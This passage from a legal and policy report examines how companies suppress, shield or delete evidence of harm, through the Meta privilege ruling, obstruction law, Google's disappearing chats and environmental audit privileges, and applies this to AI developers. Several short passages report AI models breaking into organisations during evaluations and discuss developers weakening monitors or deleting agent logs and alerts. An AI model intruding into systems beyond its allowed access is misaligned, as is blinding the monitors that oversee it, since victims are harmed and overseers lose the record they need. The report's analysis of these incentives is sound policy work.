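Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents and ruled for the District in October 2025. Her decision, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, describes messages between Meta researchers from November 2022 to July 2023. In two documents, researchers relayed advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. In another, they discussed lawyers' efforts to block or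 redesign studies of harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. The last concerned a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Federal lawsuits over the same harms had begun by then.

Williams relied on the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege. She said the exception also covers misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought legal advice to obscure its liability, but said in a footnote that she wasn't deciding whether it had done so. She rejected the argument that Meta had also given up privilege by publicly denying that it buried research.

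Meta disagreed and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. That could be true even if lawyers prevented some studies from starting. In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider and accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in recharacterising the messages, Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*.

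Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, asked the District's highest court to intervene, arguing in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* that the ruling threatened routine legal advice. Their concern is reasonable, because lawyers routinely advise clients on how to limit liability and may properly tell a researcher to delete a conclusion that the data don't support. Williams quoted only single words of the advice, such as "remove" and "limit", so outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers were correcting errors or hiding findings. But the stated reason for the advice, that investigators could use the material, suggests they were hiding findings.

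The higher court refused to intervene in July 2026. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), it would have intervened only if the record had "clearly and indisputably" ruled out fraud. So it left the order in place without endorsing Williams's broad reading of the exception. The District has since joined a settlement with Meta, and a court may never decide whether the lawyers' advice furthered a fraud.

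### Internal research at the 2026 trials

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly broken the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million, or $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. Meta said it would appeal, according to TechCentral's *Jury finds Meta enabled child exploitation*. By August the New Mexico judgment was nearly $1 billion, according to the privacy group EPIC. The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for $6 million over one young woman's mental health. Both companies said they were considering appeals, according to WTOP News' *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube validate concerns long raised by parents* (2026).

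In August, 29 states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that internal research showed young users having harmful experiences far more often than Meta disclosed. According to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*, the states also confronted the head of Instagram with a document showing that only 1.8% of teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature he had publicly promoted. In the second week of the trial, Meta settled with 47 states and several other jurisdictions for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

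The internal documents clearly hurt Meta, but some of the evidence against it would have existed even if the company had never studied harm. Any company counts how many people use a feature, and lawyers in Los Angeles used a count of this kind. It showed that only 1.1% of teenage users had turned on a daily time limit, according to The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement*. The New Mexico case grew out of an undercover operation that did not depend on Meta's own studies, in which state investigators posed as children and recorded what happened to them.

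The settlement sets up a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American, so some research may no longer depend on Meta's willingness to do it. An independent auditor will also check whether Meta complies, but will see only "relevant nonprivileged" material, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). That gives Meta a new reason to have lawyers commission its most sensitive studies. Courts may reject the privilege claims, but only if somebody learns that the studies exist and challenges the claims.

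### Less research, different wording or more lawyers?

A company that fears exposure might study a danger less, describe it differently or put lawyers in control of the work. Proving each of these would require different evidence.

To show that Meta did less research after the leak, someone would need its lists of proposed studies from before and after, with the reasons for each refusal, and nobody outside the company has published these. Savage's account and the document about blocking studies suggest that lawyers stopped some work, but Meta also laid off thousands of people in late 2022 and 2023, which could have reduced research without any legal motive. The evidence on wording is stronger. The researchers wrote their messages at the time, and Meta didn't dispute their accuracy. Savage also said that legal scrutiny had tightened so much that she couldn't have published her early 2022 reports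 a year later. Both Savage and the senators' letter describe lawyers routinely reviewing research.

There is overwhelming evidence that lawyers controlled research at the cigarette companies, and good evidence that they influenced its wording. It is less clear that the industry did less research overall, because the special projects added research, although much of it was poorly suited to finding out how dangerous cigarettes were.

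Scientists could study smokers without the tobacco industry's help, but without Meta's data they can't easily measure how often adults proposition children in VR. A blocked study at Meta may therefore leave a larger gap in public knowledge than a suppressed study at a cigarette company. The same would be true of an AI developer if no one else had full access to its model.

Leaks ended the secrecy in both cases, but they may not have made companies more open. Savage said Meta responded to Haugen's leak by "cracking down on research internally" and told researchers that this was for their own protection. Like the collective knowledge rule, the prospect of leaks makes hiding a bad result less attractive but may also discourage testing.

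### How much of this was about criminal law?

Very little of this concerned criminal liability. Wells was worried about wrongful-death suits, and the government's racketeering case was civil, although the government had to show that the companies had committed acts that are crimes, such as mail fraud. A separate criminal investigation of the industry ended in 1999 without charges against any major cigarette maker.

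The claims against Meta were also civil, covering consumer protection, children's privacy and personal injury. The investigators Meta's lawyers had in mind were enforcing civil laws. The New Mexico operation led to criminal charges against individuals, but not against the company. Even the crime-fraud ruling in Washington didn't depend on a crime, because Williams accepted other serious misconduct as enough.

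## What does the law do when a company stops keeping records?

Destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, but never making the record is usually legal. A lawyer who told staff today to make no notes or lists, as Kendrick Wells did at Brown & Williamson, would face much less legal risk than one who shredded reports to keep them from investigators. Disappearing messages are an intermediate case, because the company creates a record that lasts only a day or so.

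### When is it a crime to delete a file?

The main statute is section 1519 of the federal criminal code. Its current text covers anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record with the intent to obstruct a federal investigation, including acts done "in relation to or contemplation of" one (Civic Source, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, 2026).

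Suppose an engineer deletes a test report in March because she expects a federal agency to ask for it one day, and the agency opens an investigation in June. Prosecutors can charge her under section 1519 even though there was no investigation in March. They would have to prove that she meant to obstruct one, so she is innocent if she was only clearing disk space. The law firm McGuireWoods warns that companies often don't tell staff to preserve documents until an investigation or lawsuit has begun, and somebody may already have broken the law by then.

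According to McGuireWoods, leaving something out of a log or report can also count as falsifying it, and prosecutors don't have to show that the omission was material. An engineer who writes up nine test runs but leaves out a tenth, in which the AI model broke into a real system, may commit a crime if she means to mislead federal investigators. She probably commits no crime if she writes no report at all, so someone who wants to hide a result takes less legal risk by writing nothing than by writing an incomplete report.

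Congress passed section 1519 in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded documents. Andersen's managers had told employees to follow the firm's document retention policy, which in practice meant destroying papers as regulatory scrutiny grew. Shredding one's own files before a proceeding began wasn't yet a clear-cut federal crime, so prosecutors had to use section 1512, a witness-tampering law, and rely on what the law firm Proskauer calls the "legal fiction" that Andersen's offence was persuading other people to shred.

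A jury convicted Andersen in 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the verdict in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), but by then the firm had all but ceased to exist. According to Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, the Court held that a defendant must be conscious of doing wrong and must have a particular official proceeding in mind.

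Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory Too Little Too Late* notes that the Court also called retention policies common in business, even when a company adopts them partly to keep information from others, including the government. A manager who tells staff to follow a valid policy in ordinary circumstances does nothing wrong. So a company can openly plan to delete old emails to keep them from future opponents, provided it sets the schedule before it has any particular trouble to hide.

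Section 1519 may have narrowed that freedom, because it doesn't require a link to a particular official proceeding. A prosecutor could argue that a company that deletes all its safety tests after a week, in case a regulator ever asks, is acting in contemplation of an investigation. But it would be hard to prove that motive behind a general deletion schedule, and the company could cite the Supreme Court's comments in its defense.

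Two later Supreme Court decisions narrowed the obstruction laws but changed little for companies, because the laws still clearly cover corporate files. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman had thrown undersized fish overboard to hide them from federal officers. The Justice Department (2014) argued that section 1519 covered all physical evidence, but the Court limited the section's term "tangible object" to things that record or preserve information. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), which concerned the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the Court held that a broad clause in section 1512 applies only to interference with records or other things used in an official proceeding.

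Electronic files almost certainly count as records, although *Obstruction of Justice in the Digital Age* (2016) found that most courts had assumed so or ignored the question. An AI model is a harder case. If a developer deletes a misbehaving model to keep investigators from examining it, prosecutors would have to argue that the model is a record, or an object that preserves information. No court seems to have decided this.

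| What the company does | Likely legal result in the United States |
|---|---|
| Deletes files to obstruct a federal investigation it expects | Crime under section 1519 |
| Deletes files on a routine schedule, with no dispute in prospect | Normally lawful |
| Lets the schedule keep running once it should expect a lawsuit | Civil sanctions, and possibly a crime if it means to obstruct |
| Leaves a finding out of a report to mislead federal investigators | Possibly a crime under section 1519 |
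| Never writes the finding down | Normally lawful, unless a law requires the record |

The exception in the last row can matter a lot. The Bank of New England's crime was failing to file reports that the law required. When Congress passed section 1519, it also required accounting firms to keep their audit papers on public companies for five years, so auditors no longer have the choice that Andersen had.

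The law generally doesn't require people to write things down, for good reason. Most conversations at work leave no record, and a legislature would struggle to define which ones should. Investigators can also question the people who took part, although memories are weaker evidence than documents.

### Lost evidence in civil lawsuits

In civil cases, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers electronic information that a company should have kept because it expected or faced a lawsuit. The rule applies if the company lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it and nobody can recover or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair the harm.

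Harsher sanctions require proof that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the information. Carelessness is not enough, however much evidence was lost. If intent is proved, the judge may tell jurors to presume that the lost material was unfavourable, let them decide whether to infer it, or rule against the company without a trial.

### Google's disappearing chats

Starting in 2008, Google deleted internal chats after 24 hours unless an employee turned "history on", according to the ABA Journal. It kept doing this after it received notice to preserve evidence for a federal antitrust investigation, and left employees to decide which chats were relevant and save them. Google changed the default only after the government asked the court for sanctions, and had deleted years of chats by then, according to Taft's *Court Rules Google Violated Antitrust Laws*.

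Google's employees understood what the history-off setting was for. *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* (Edelman, 2025) quotes training material that called chat "better than email" because Google didn't retain it. In one chat, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked whether the group could change its setting to history off. Edelman is a critic of Google, but he is quoting the company's own words.

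Google also ran a "Communicate with Care" programme, which taught staff to add a lawyer to sensitive emails. Its antitrust training discouraged terms such as "market share" and "dominance", much as General Motors had discouraged "defect". According to a letter from plaintiffs in the advertising case, which Edelman summarises, Pichai admitted marking emails as privileged to show that they were confidential, without seeking legal advice. The company was preparing for civil antitrust suits and regulators, and nobody has charged it with a crime over the chats.

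Three federal judges considered this conduct, and only one imposed a sanction. Epic Games, which makes the game Fortnite, had sued Google over its control of the market for Android apps. In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had willfully failed to preserve relevant chats, intending to keep them out of the lawsuit. He did not order jurors to presume that the deleted messages would have been unfavourable to Google. The Northern District of California's *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023) said that they "may infer" this.

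The jury found against Google in December 2023. One juror called the missing chats "concerning", according to the headline of MLex's *Google's failure to preserve internal chats 'concerning'*, but it is impossible to say how much the instruction contributed to the verdict. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025).

In its case over internet search, the Justice Department (2024) told Judge Amit Mehta that Google didn't contest three of the rule's requirements: it had lost the chats, it had failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and nobody could recover them. The department asked him to presume that the chats were unfavourable and that Google had intended to maintain its monopoly, and to stop Google from arguing that a lack of evidence showed there was nothing to find.

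In August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly. He was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail", but he imposed no sanctions because he had enough evidence without the deleted chats. Another reason, according to JD Supra's *Antitrust Sanctions*, was that he thought Google's intent was irrelevant to the claims. He warned that any company that leaves its employees to preserve evidence "does so at its own peril" (Scarcella 2024, *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence*).

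Judge Leonie Brinkema reached much the same result in April 2025 in the government's case against Google over advertising technology. She wrote that Google's treatment of evidence and misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable", but that sanctions were unnecessary because the government had won anyway, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*. The following month, plaintiffs in a New York advertising case asked permission to seek a sanction like Donato's.

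The reasoning in the two government cases is sensible, because a judge who has already found a company liable gains little by presuming things against it. But it means that the company faces no extra penalty for deleting evidence when its opponent wins. A sanction matters much more when the opponent has too little other evidence to win, but then there may be fewer documents left to prove that the company meant to destroy evidence. Google's critics could prove its intent largely because employees had discussed the setting in messages that survived. Intent would be harder to prove against a company that never explained its deletion policy in writing.

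Google lost all three cases despite its practices, but those practices may have helped it for years in disputes that it settled or that nobody took to court.

### How prosecutors judge disappearing messages

The Justice Department has changed its policy on messaging apps several times. In 2017 it required companies seeking credit for cooperating in foreign bribery cases to ban apps that don't retain messages, and it relaxed this in 2019, according to the Texas Lawbook. Its March 2023 guidance on evaluating compliance programmes tells prosecutors to look at which channels employees use, what the company's policies are and how it manages the risks, according to Vinson & Elkins' *Updated DOJ Guidance on Devices and Ephemeral Messaging*. A company can allow disappearing messages if it has good reasons and preserves business communications as far as possible.

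The department updated this guidance in September 2024 and added the risks of using AI. It also applies to companies that make AI, although it focuses much more on how a company prevents crime by its staff than on how it tests its products. Mayer Brown's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy For All Criminal Matters* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the department published its first single policy on corporate criminal enforcement for all its divisions. Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential* reports that the 2024 guidance was still in use that spring, and lists keeping business messages, including disappearing ones, among the steps that prosecutors expect after misconduct.

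In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division went further and rewrote their standard preservation letters and subpoenas to mention chat and disappearing messages explicitly. A company that receives such a letter can't plausibly claim it thought the duty to preserve records covered only email, and one that keeps deleting messages risks an obstruction charge.

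Joe Murphy (2025), in *10 Reasons Why DOJ’s Foray Into Ephemeral Messaging Is Misguided*, objects that the DOJ's guidance on ephemeral messaging turns workplaces into a "surveillance state". His concern about private conversations is reasonable, and employees who expect prosecutors to read everything may talk in person instead. The guidance also has a limited effect on a company that doesn't expect prosecution, because failing to follow it is not an offence, and prosecutors consider it when deciding whether to charge the company with something else.

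### Records that nobody decides to write

An AI developer's computers record most of what happens automatically, whereas an engineer at General Motors had to choose to write "dangerous". Training runs save measurements and copies of the model at intervals. An agent working on a task leaves a log of the commands it ran and the replies it received. Automated monitors, often AI models themselves, read these logs and flag suspicious behaviour.

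Automatic logs should make defensive ignorance harder, since telling staff to choose their words carefully does not change what is in a log file. Anthropic could discover its models' three intrusions because it still had the transcripts of its evaluation runs. If it had routinely deleted those transcripts after a few days, it might have had nothing to review.

The developer therefore decides how much to log, how long to keep the logs, how suspicious an action must be before a monitor raises an alert, and whether anyone reads the alerts. An alert that no employee has read probably isn't the company's knowledge, since software isn't an employee. But it is information that the company has, so it could help to prove that the company had "reason to know". A developer worried about that standard would have a motive to delete unread alerts quickly or make its monitors less sensitive.

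Retention limits could become a new way for developers to avoid keeping evidence of danger, with unusually little legal risk. A 30-day limit on agent logs looks like routine record management, and under the Supreme Court's reasoning in the Andersen case it normally is. If an attack takes three months to trace to the developer's agent, the log will already have been deleted. The developer would have broken no duty to preserve it, unless it already had reason to expect a lawsuit or had set the limit to obstruct an investigation.

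Like the privilege claim in the worked example, early deletion can make a developer's knowledge so hard to prove that the developer is better off hiding a bad test result than testing honestly. Civil sanctions for deletion wouldn't remove this incentive, because Rule 37(e) doesn't apply in criminal cases. Prosecutors could show jurors that the developer had destroyed evidence, but they would still have to prove its knowledge beyond reasonable doubt.

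So far it is a prediction that AI developers will shorten their retention periods to avoid liability. There is no public evidence that any has done so, and developers often have a commercial interest in keeping transcripts, which are useful for training better models and finding faults.

### Good reasons to delete

Users tell chatbots about medical, legal and family matters, and European data protection law requires companies not to keep personal data longer than they need it. Some developers offer to keep no record of what their business customers send. In May 2025 a magistrate judge hearing the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep chatbot output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had chosen to erase. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises, and the order ended that autumn. The judge later told OpenAI to hand over a sample of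 20 million anonymised conversations. A developer could reasonably conclude that someone will eventually demand whatever it stores.

Security is another reason to delete records. A complete transcript of an AI model breaking into a hospital's network is close to a set of instructions, and may contain working passwords. Deleting it protects the hospital if someone later breaks into the developer's systems. Deleting records also saves money on storage when thousands of agents run all day, and on lawyers to search old files during a lawsuit.

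These reasons justify some kinds of deletion better than others. Privacy is a strong reason to delete a customer's conversations, but a weak one to delete a test that the developer ran on its own model with invented data. Security is a reason to restrict access to a dangerous transcript or remove the passwords from it, but only sometimes a reason to destroy it. Storage cost is a reason to delete raw logs, which are enormous, but hardly a reason to delete monitors' alerts or summaries of test results.

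An outsider could learn something from comparing a developer's retention periods. If it keeps ordinary transcripts for years to train new models but deletes its monitors' alerts after a week, privacy and cost can't explain the difference. The developer would also look suspicious if it shortened the retention period for alerts soon after a serious incident, or if its lawyers set the period without consulting the safety team. These facts wouldn't prove an intent to obstruct, but they would give prosecutors or civil opponents a reason to ask who chose the retention period and why. Unless a law requires developers to keep such records, a developer with a plausible answer would normally have done nothing illegal.

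## Did protection for environmental self-audits make companies look harder?

Promises of leniency probably led some companies to report more of their violations, though mostly minor ones. There is little evidence that letting companies keep their audits secret made them look harder for violations.

A company that keeps candid reviews of its own failings takes a legal risk that it could avoid by deleting its records sooner. American courts and legislatures have tried to reduce that risk by keeping such reviews out of court and by reducing the punishment for companies that report what they find. Companies mainly feared civil suits and regulators' fines, although some of the rules also deal with prosecution.

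### A privilege for self-criticism

The self-critical analysis privilege would let an organisation refuse to hand over a frank review of its own failings, even if no lawyer took part in the review. It began with a malpractice suit over the death of Frank Bredice at Doctors Hospital in December 1966. The plaintiff asked for the minutes of staff meetings about Bredice's death.

In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), Judge Corcoran of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused a request for the minutes of confidential meetings that doctors held to learn how to treat patients better. He thought the doctors would stop holding the meetings if opponents in court could read the minutes. He made the privilege qualified, so a judge could still order disclosure in exceptional circumstances.

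Corcoran cited no evidence that the meetings would stop, and that seems unlikely, because the body that accredited hospitals expected staff to review their clinical work at least monthly. The greater danger was that doctors would say less in the meetings.

In *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court was sceptical of a similar argument. The university had denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, who complained of discrimination, and the commission demanded her file and those of five male colleagues. The university said that professors would stop writing candid evaluations if outsiders could read them, but all nine justices rejected its claim.

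The justices reasoned that Congress had given the agency a right to relevant evidence without exempting these files, where proof of discrimination was most likely to be found. They expected writers, publishers and law firms to want such a privilege too if universities had one. They also doubted that disclosure would do much harm to candour. Some evaluators might become less frank, but others might improve their evaluations by backing up their opinions with specific examples to protect themselves from accusations of bias.

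### Why a ship's safety minutes weren't secret

Kevin Dowling, first mate of a cruise ship in Hawaii, injured his back in a fall. He blamed oil leaking from a defective device that guided the mooring lines, and sued the cruise line. The company gave him heavily edited extracts from four meetings of the ship's safety committee and withheld the rest on the ground that it was self-critical analysis. A jury found that the company hadn't been negligent.

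In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that no such privilege protects routine safety reviews that a company conducts voluntarily before an accident, and it ordered a new trial. The judges reasoned that companies have other reasons to carry out these reviews, above all to avoid lawsuits over unsafe conditions, but also because a reputation for danger drives away customers and good employees. They also saw no point in collecting information about hazards on a ship and then keeping it secret.

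They also considered what injured people would lose without safety reviews, which can show whether a company knew about a hazard, thought it dangerous and sent somebody to repair it. Customers would find it almost impossible to prove the malice needed for punitive damages, or to show that a manufacturer had concealed a danger.

The Ninth Circuit supported its view by noting that carmakers kept testing after the Grimshaw verdict against Ford. But General Motors' training slides show that a company can keep testing while teaching its engineers what not to write. The court's reasoning is stronger for companies like this cruise line, whose own crew and passengers fall on its decks, than for companies whose products mainly endanger strangers.

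The judges were more open to secrecy after an accident, when a lawsuit is a real prospect and people may be more reluctant to speak frankly about causes. They did not object to a Pennsylvania judge's decision to protect the opinions and recommendations in a railway's accident report. They also saw an argument for protecting damaging assessments that the government forces a company to write, because it may be unfair to make a company prepare evidence against itself.

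In *Union Pacific Railroad Company v. Mower* (2000), the Ninth Circuit called self-critical analysis a "novel privilege" that it had not recognised. The railway wanted to stop Brent Mower, its former director of occupational and environmental issues, from testifying about a study of workers' injuries. The judges lifted an order that had silenced him, mainly because his confidentiality agreement had expired in 1995.

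Some trial judges have been more sympathetic. In 1994 a federal court in Florida ruled that a chemical company's retrospective assessments of pollution were privileged in a private suit, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1995). The judge compared the privilege to the rule that stops plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence. But when a company commissions a review, it can't know whether it will get a sympathetic judge. Lindsay and Solbakken, in *Dispelling Suspicions as to the Existence of the Self-Evaluative Privilege*, describe the privilege's "badgered existence" in their own part of the federal court system.

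This uncertainty pushes companies back to ordinary attorney-client privilege, which can distort what they review. A board at the San Diego County sheriff's office met with a lawyer to review deaths in custody and other serious incidents. In *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held, over a dissent, that the board's reports were privileged because the board's main purpose was to limit legal liability. The board had not reviewed natural deaths, about half of all deaths in custody, partly because they carried little legal risk, and California's state auditor had criticised it for this.

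### What a Texas company can keep secret

Oregon passed a statute in 1993 that made environmental audit reports privileged, and several other states followed. Governors and legislators in these states wanted companies to inspect themselves without creating evidence that opponents could use against them. The Texas version, which is unusually detailed, has applied to audits since May 1995. The text now in force is the Texas Legislature's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act* (2017).

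The Texas act covers a systematic, voluntary check of whether a business complies with environmental or workplace safety law, which the company normally has six months to complete. Suppose a paint factory checks its waste storage and finds leaking drums. The interviews, photographs, lab results, internal memos and repair plan are all part of the audit report, and the factory can withhold them in civil suits and from state regulators. The inspector who found the drums can testify about the leak but not about the report.

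The privilege has limits that protect the public:

- It doesn't cover information that the law already requires the factory to collect or report, or anything that regulators or outsiders find for themselves.
- A judge who has read the report in private can order its release if the factory claimed the privilege for a fraudulent purpose.
- The judge can also order its release if the factory found a violation and didn't promptly start to correct it and keep working on it with reasonable diligence.

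A factory that finds the leak and hides the report therefore loses its protection in principle, but its opponent must prove, without having seen the report, that an exception applies. A neighbour whose well is contaminated might succeed, because the contamination suggests that nobody fixed the leak. Someone with a less visible injury might never learn that the audit took place.

An audit report is also easier to share than a lawyer's memo. A company can show it to employees who need to fix the problem, or to an insurer or lender under a confidentiality agreement, without losing the privilege. Hacked companies had no such assurance when their lawyers withheld forensic reports from insurers. In 2013 Texas also extended the act to companies that audit a business before buying it, according to the *Guide to the Audit Privilege Act* from TCEQ, the state's environmental regulator.

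A manager who feared prison would gain little from the act, because the privilege applies only in civil and administrative cases and doesn't keep an audit report from prosecutors. If prosecutors use the report in a criminal case, the company can still withhold it from everyone else. A state statute also generally doesn't bind federal judges in cases under federal law, where they apply their own rules on privilege.

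Texas also waives state civil and administrative penalties, but not criminal ones, for a company that promptly reports a violation found in its audit, corrects it and cooperates. The company must have told the regulator before starting the audit, and the violation must not have caused an injury on the site, serious harm outside it, or an imminent and substantial risk of either.

### Leniency without secrecy

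The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed audit privileges. It argued that they hid evidence of wrongdoing from investigators and from people living near a polluter, and that companies would inspect themselves even without a privilege. In December 1995 it issued an alternative, the Audit Policy, in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995). An interim version had drawn objections, but Banks (1996), in *EPA's New Enforcement Policy*, called the December policy a reliable roadmap for companies. The EPA revised the policy in April 2000.

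The revised policy, EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), has nine conditions. A company must discover the violation voluntarily, through an audit or a compliance management system rather than monitoring that the law requires. It must report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, and before the government or a private plaintiff would have found it. It must also correct the violation, repair any damage, prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm or may pose an imminent and substantial danger.

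EPA divides a civil penalty into the money a company saved by breaking the rules and a punitive part that reflects how bad the violation was. A company that meets all nine conditions pays none of the punitive part. If it found the violation by chance but meets the other eight conditions, it pays a quarter of the punitive part.

Suppose a factory saved $30,000 by delaying a repair, and the punitive part of its penalty would be $100,000. It would owe $130,000 if inspectors caught the violation, $55,000 if it found the violation by chance and reported it, and $30,000 if it found the violation in an audit and reported it. EPA normally insists on collecting the $30,000 so that companies can't undercut competitors who complied on time.

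The agency also promises not to routinely request audit reports to find violations to pursue, a policy it has followed since 1986. It can still request information if it has independent evidence of a violation.

EPA generally won't recommend that the Justice Department criminally prosecute a company that meets the last eight conditions, acted in good faith and takes systematic steps to prevent a recurrence. The promise doesn't apply if company officials took part in the violation, concealed it or were willfully blind to it. It also doesn't protect individuals, and the Justice Department ultimately decides whether to prosecute.

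| | Texas audit act | EPA Audit Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company withhold the report? | Yes, in most state civil and administrative cases | No, but EPA doesn't routinely ask for it |
| Civil penalty after disclosure | None from the state | No punitive part after an audit, a quarter of it otherwise |
| Criminal case | Prosecutors can use the report, and there is no immunity | EPA usually doesn't recommend charging the company |
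| Violations involving serious harm | No immunity from penalties | No leniency |

The Justice Department makes a broader offer to companies that discover their own crimes. Under a policy that its Criminal Division revised in May 2025, prosecutors decline to charge a company that voluntarily and promptly reports misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances, such as severe harm. The company still gives up its profits from the crime. The department's March 2026 policy for all its divisions takes the same general approach. A report doesn't count as voluntary if the law already required it. This offer addresses the fear of conviction much more directly than the Texas privilege does.

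### What companies did

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the Audit Policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the number of disclosures had risen every year. In an EPA survey of companies that had used the policy, 88% said they would use it again, but the survey didn't include companies that the policy's terms had deterred.

A 1995 Price Waterhouse survey, which the agency cites, is more informative about motives. More than 90% of companies that conducted audits said one reason was to find and correct violations before inspectors found them. More than half of respondents said they would audit more in exchange for lower penalties. That was only a stated intention, and companies lobbying for lower penalties had a reason to state it. But the survey suggests that fear of inspectors already led many companies to audit.

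*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, questioned EPA's account of the policy's success. They compared violations companies had disclosed under the policy with violations the agency had found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor. They more often concerned reporting, such as missing paperwork, and less often emissions.

The terms of the policy could explain this pattern. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of finding a violation, and if they find it, the company must pay a $100,000 punitive penalty and fix the problem. If the company reports the violation itself, it pays only for the fix. Ignoring any profit from the delay, reporting is cheaper than silence only if the fix costs less than about $11,000. Late paperwork costs very little to correct, but a new chimney filter could cost far more. If the chance of discovery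 were 50%, reporting would be cheaper for any violation that cost less than $100,000 to fix.

The comparison is limited because a company might find a serious leak in an audit and repair it without telling anyone, which would reduce pollution without adding to the count of disclosures. Companies that audit themselves may also have fewer serious violations to find. So the study is better evidence about what companies disclosed than about how hard they looked.

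In a 2008 article, "Coerced Confessions", Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reported that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had immunity for what they reported, or if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. Sarah Stafford, in a 2007 study of hazardous waste, likewise found that frequently inspected facilities disclosed more often. Leniency seems to work mainly on companies that expect to be caught, as Arlen's analysis of fines for employees' crimes would predict.

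Stafford also found that facilities that disclosed were less likely to be inspected afterwards. That could be a sensible use of inspectors' time, or it could let a company admit to something trivial to keep inspectors away from something worse. Somewhat reassuringly, a later study by Toffel and Short found that companies that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. But a company that volunteers may already have decided to clean up, so the programme may not have caused the improvement.

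These studies mostly concern leniency. To measure the effect of privilege, researchers would have to compare audits at similar companies in states with and without it, but privileged audits are by design hard to count. States that passed privilege laws may also have had weaker enforcement or more influential industries, and either could change how often companies audited themselves.

### From pollution rules to AI tests

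EPA can generally collect civil penalties from a factory that exceeded a pollution limit without realising it, so the factory might prefer to find the violation first and pay less under a lenient policy. An AI developer facing an offence that requires knowledge has no such motive. In the worked example, the developer pays nothing if it doesn't test, and even with complete forgiveness it would still have to pay for the test and any safeguards.

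Leniency could help if courts sometimes treated developers that didn't know about a danger as if they had known. Forgiving developers that reported a dangerous capability and added reasonable safeguards would encourage testing in much the same way as a legal defence for having reasonable safeguards.

The developer would also need a violation to disclose. An environmental audit compares a factory with an existing rule, such as a limit on what it may discharge. A dangerous-capability evaluation looks for abilities that may be new, and discovering one is not a violation. The Texas act wouldn't cover such a test, however dangerous the result, because the test doesn't check compliance with environmental or workplace safety law. To protect AI testing, legislators would have to define the protected activity without relying on a list of rules.

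Correction is also harder to verify for AI. An inspector can return to the paint factory and see whether the drums still leak, but a developer can add safeguards that stop every attack it tries, and an outsider may still find a new one the following week. The EPA policy's exclusion for imminent and substantial danger would also fit AI poorly. It makes sense for a factory that has already poisoned a river, but it could deny leniency to a developer that reports a seriously dangerous model before anyone is harmed, which is the kind of report regulators should want.

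The Audit Policy would transfer best to AI incidents that have already happened. When Anthropic reviewed its evaluation runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, it was in much the same position as a factory that finds a past spill. If those intrusions were an offence under a law like Slabe's, regulators could lower the penalty for a company that disclosed them promptly, helped the victims and changed its test environment. They would have to decide whether harm to the victims ruled out leniency. If it always did, developers would have less reason to review their old logs.

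A developer may avoid testing, however lenient the law is, if it expects a published bad result to drive customers away. A privilege could remove that obstacle by letting the developer keep the result secret. But the privilege would also keep the result from a hospital that the model might attack, and might make it harder to prove that the developer had buried a result.

A narrower rule could copy two features of the Texas act by letting the developer give results to regulators and insurers in confidence, and removing the protection if the developer didn't act on them. It could also require the developer to tell a regulator the model and general scope of each protected test beforehand, so that the regulator would know to ask about any test whose results it didn't receive. Texas requires such notice only from companies that want immunity. A developer that wanted to avoid questions could still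 run the test without protection, or not run it.

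## How do medicine, aviation and product liability protect safety records?

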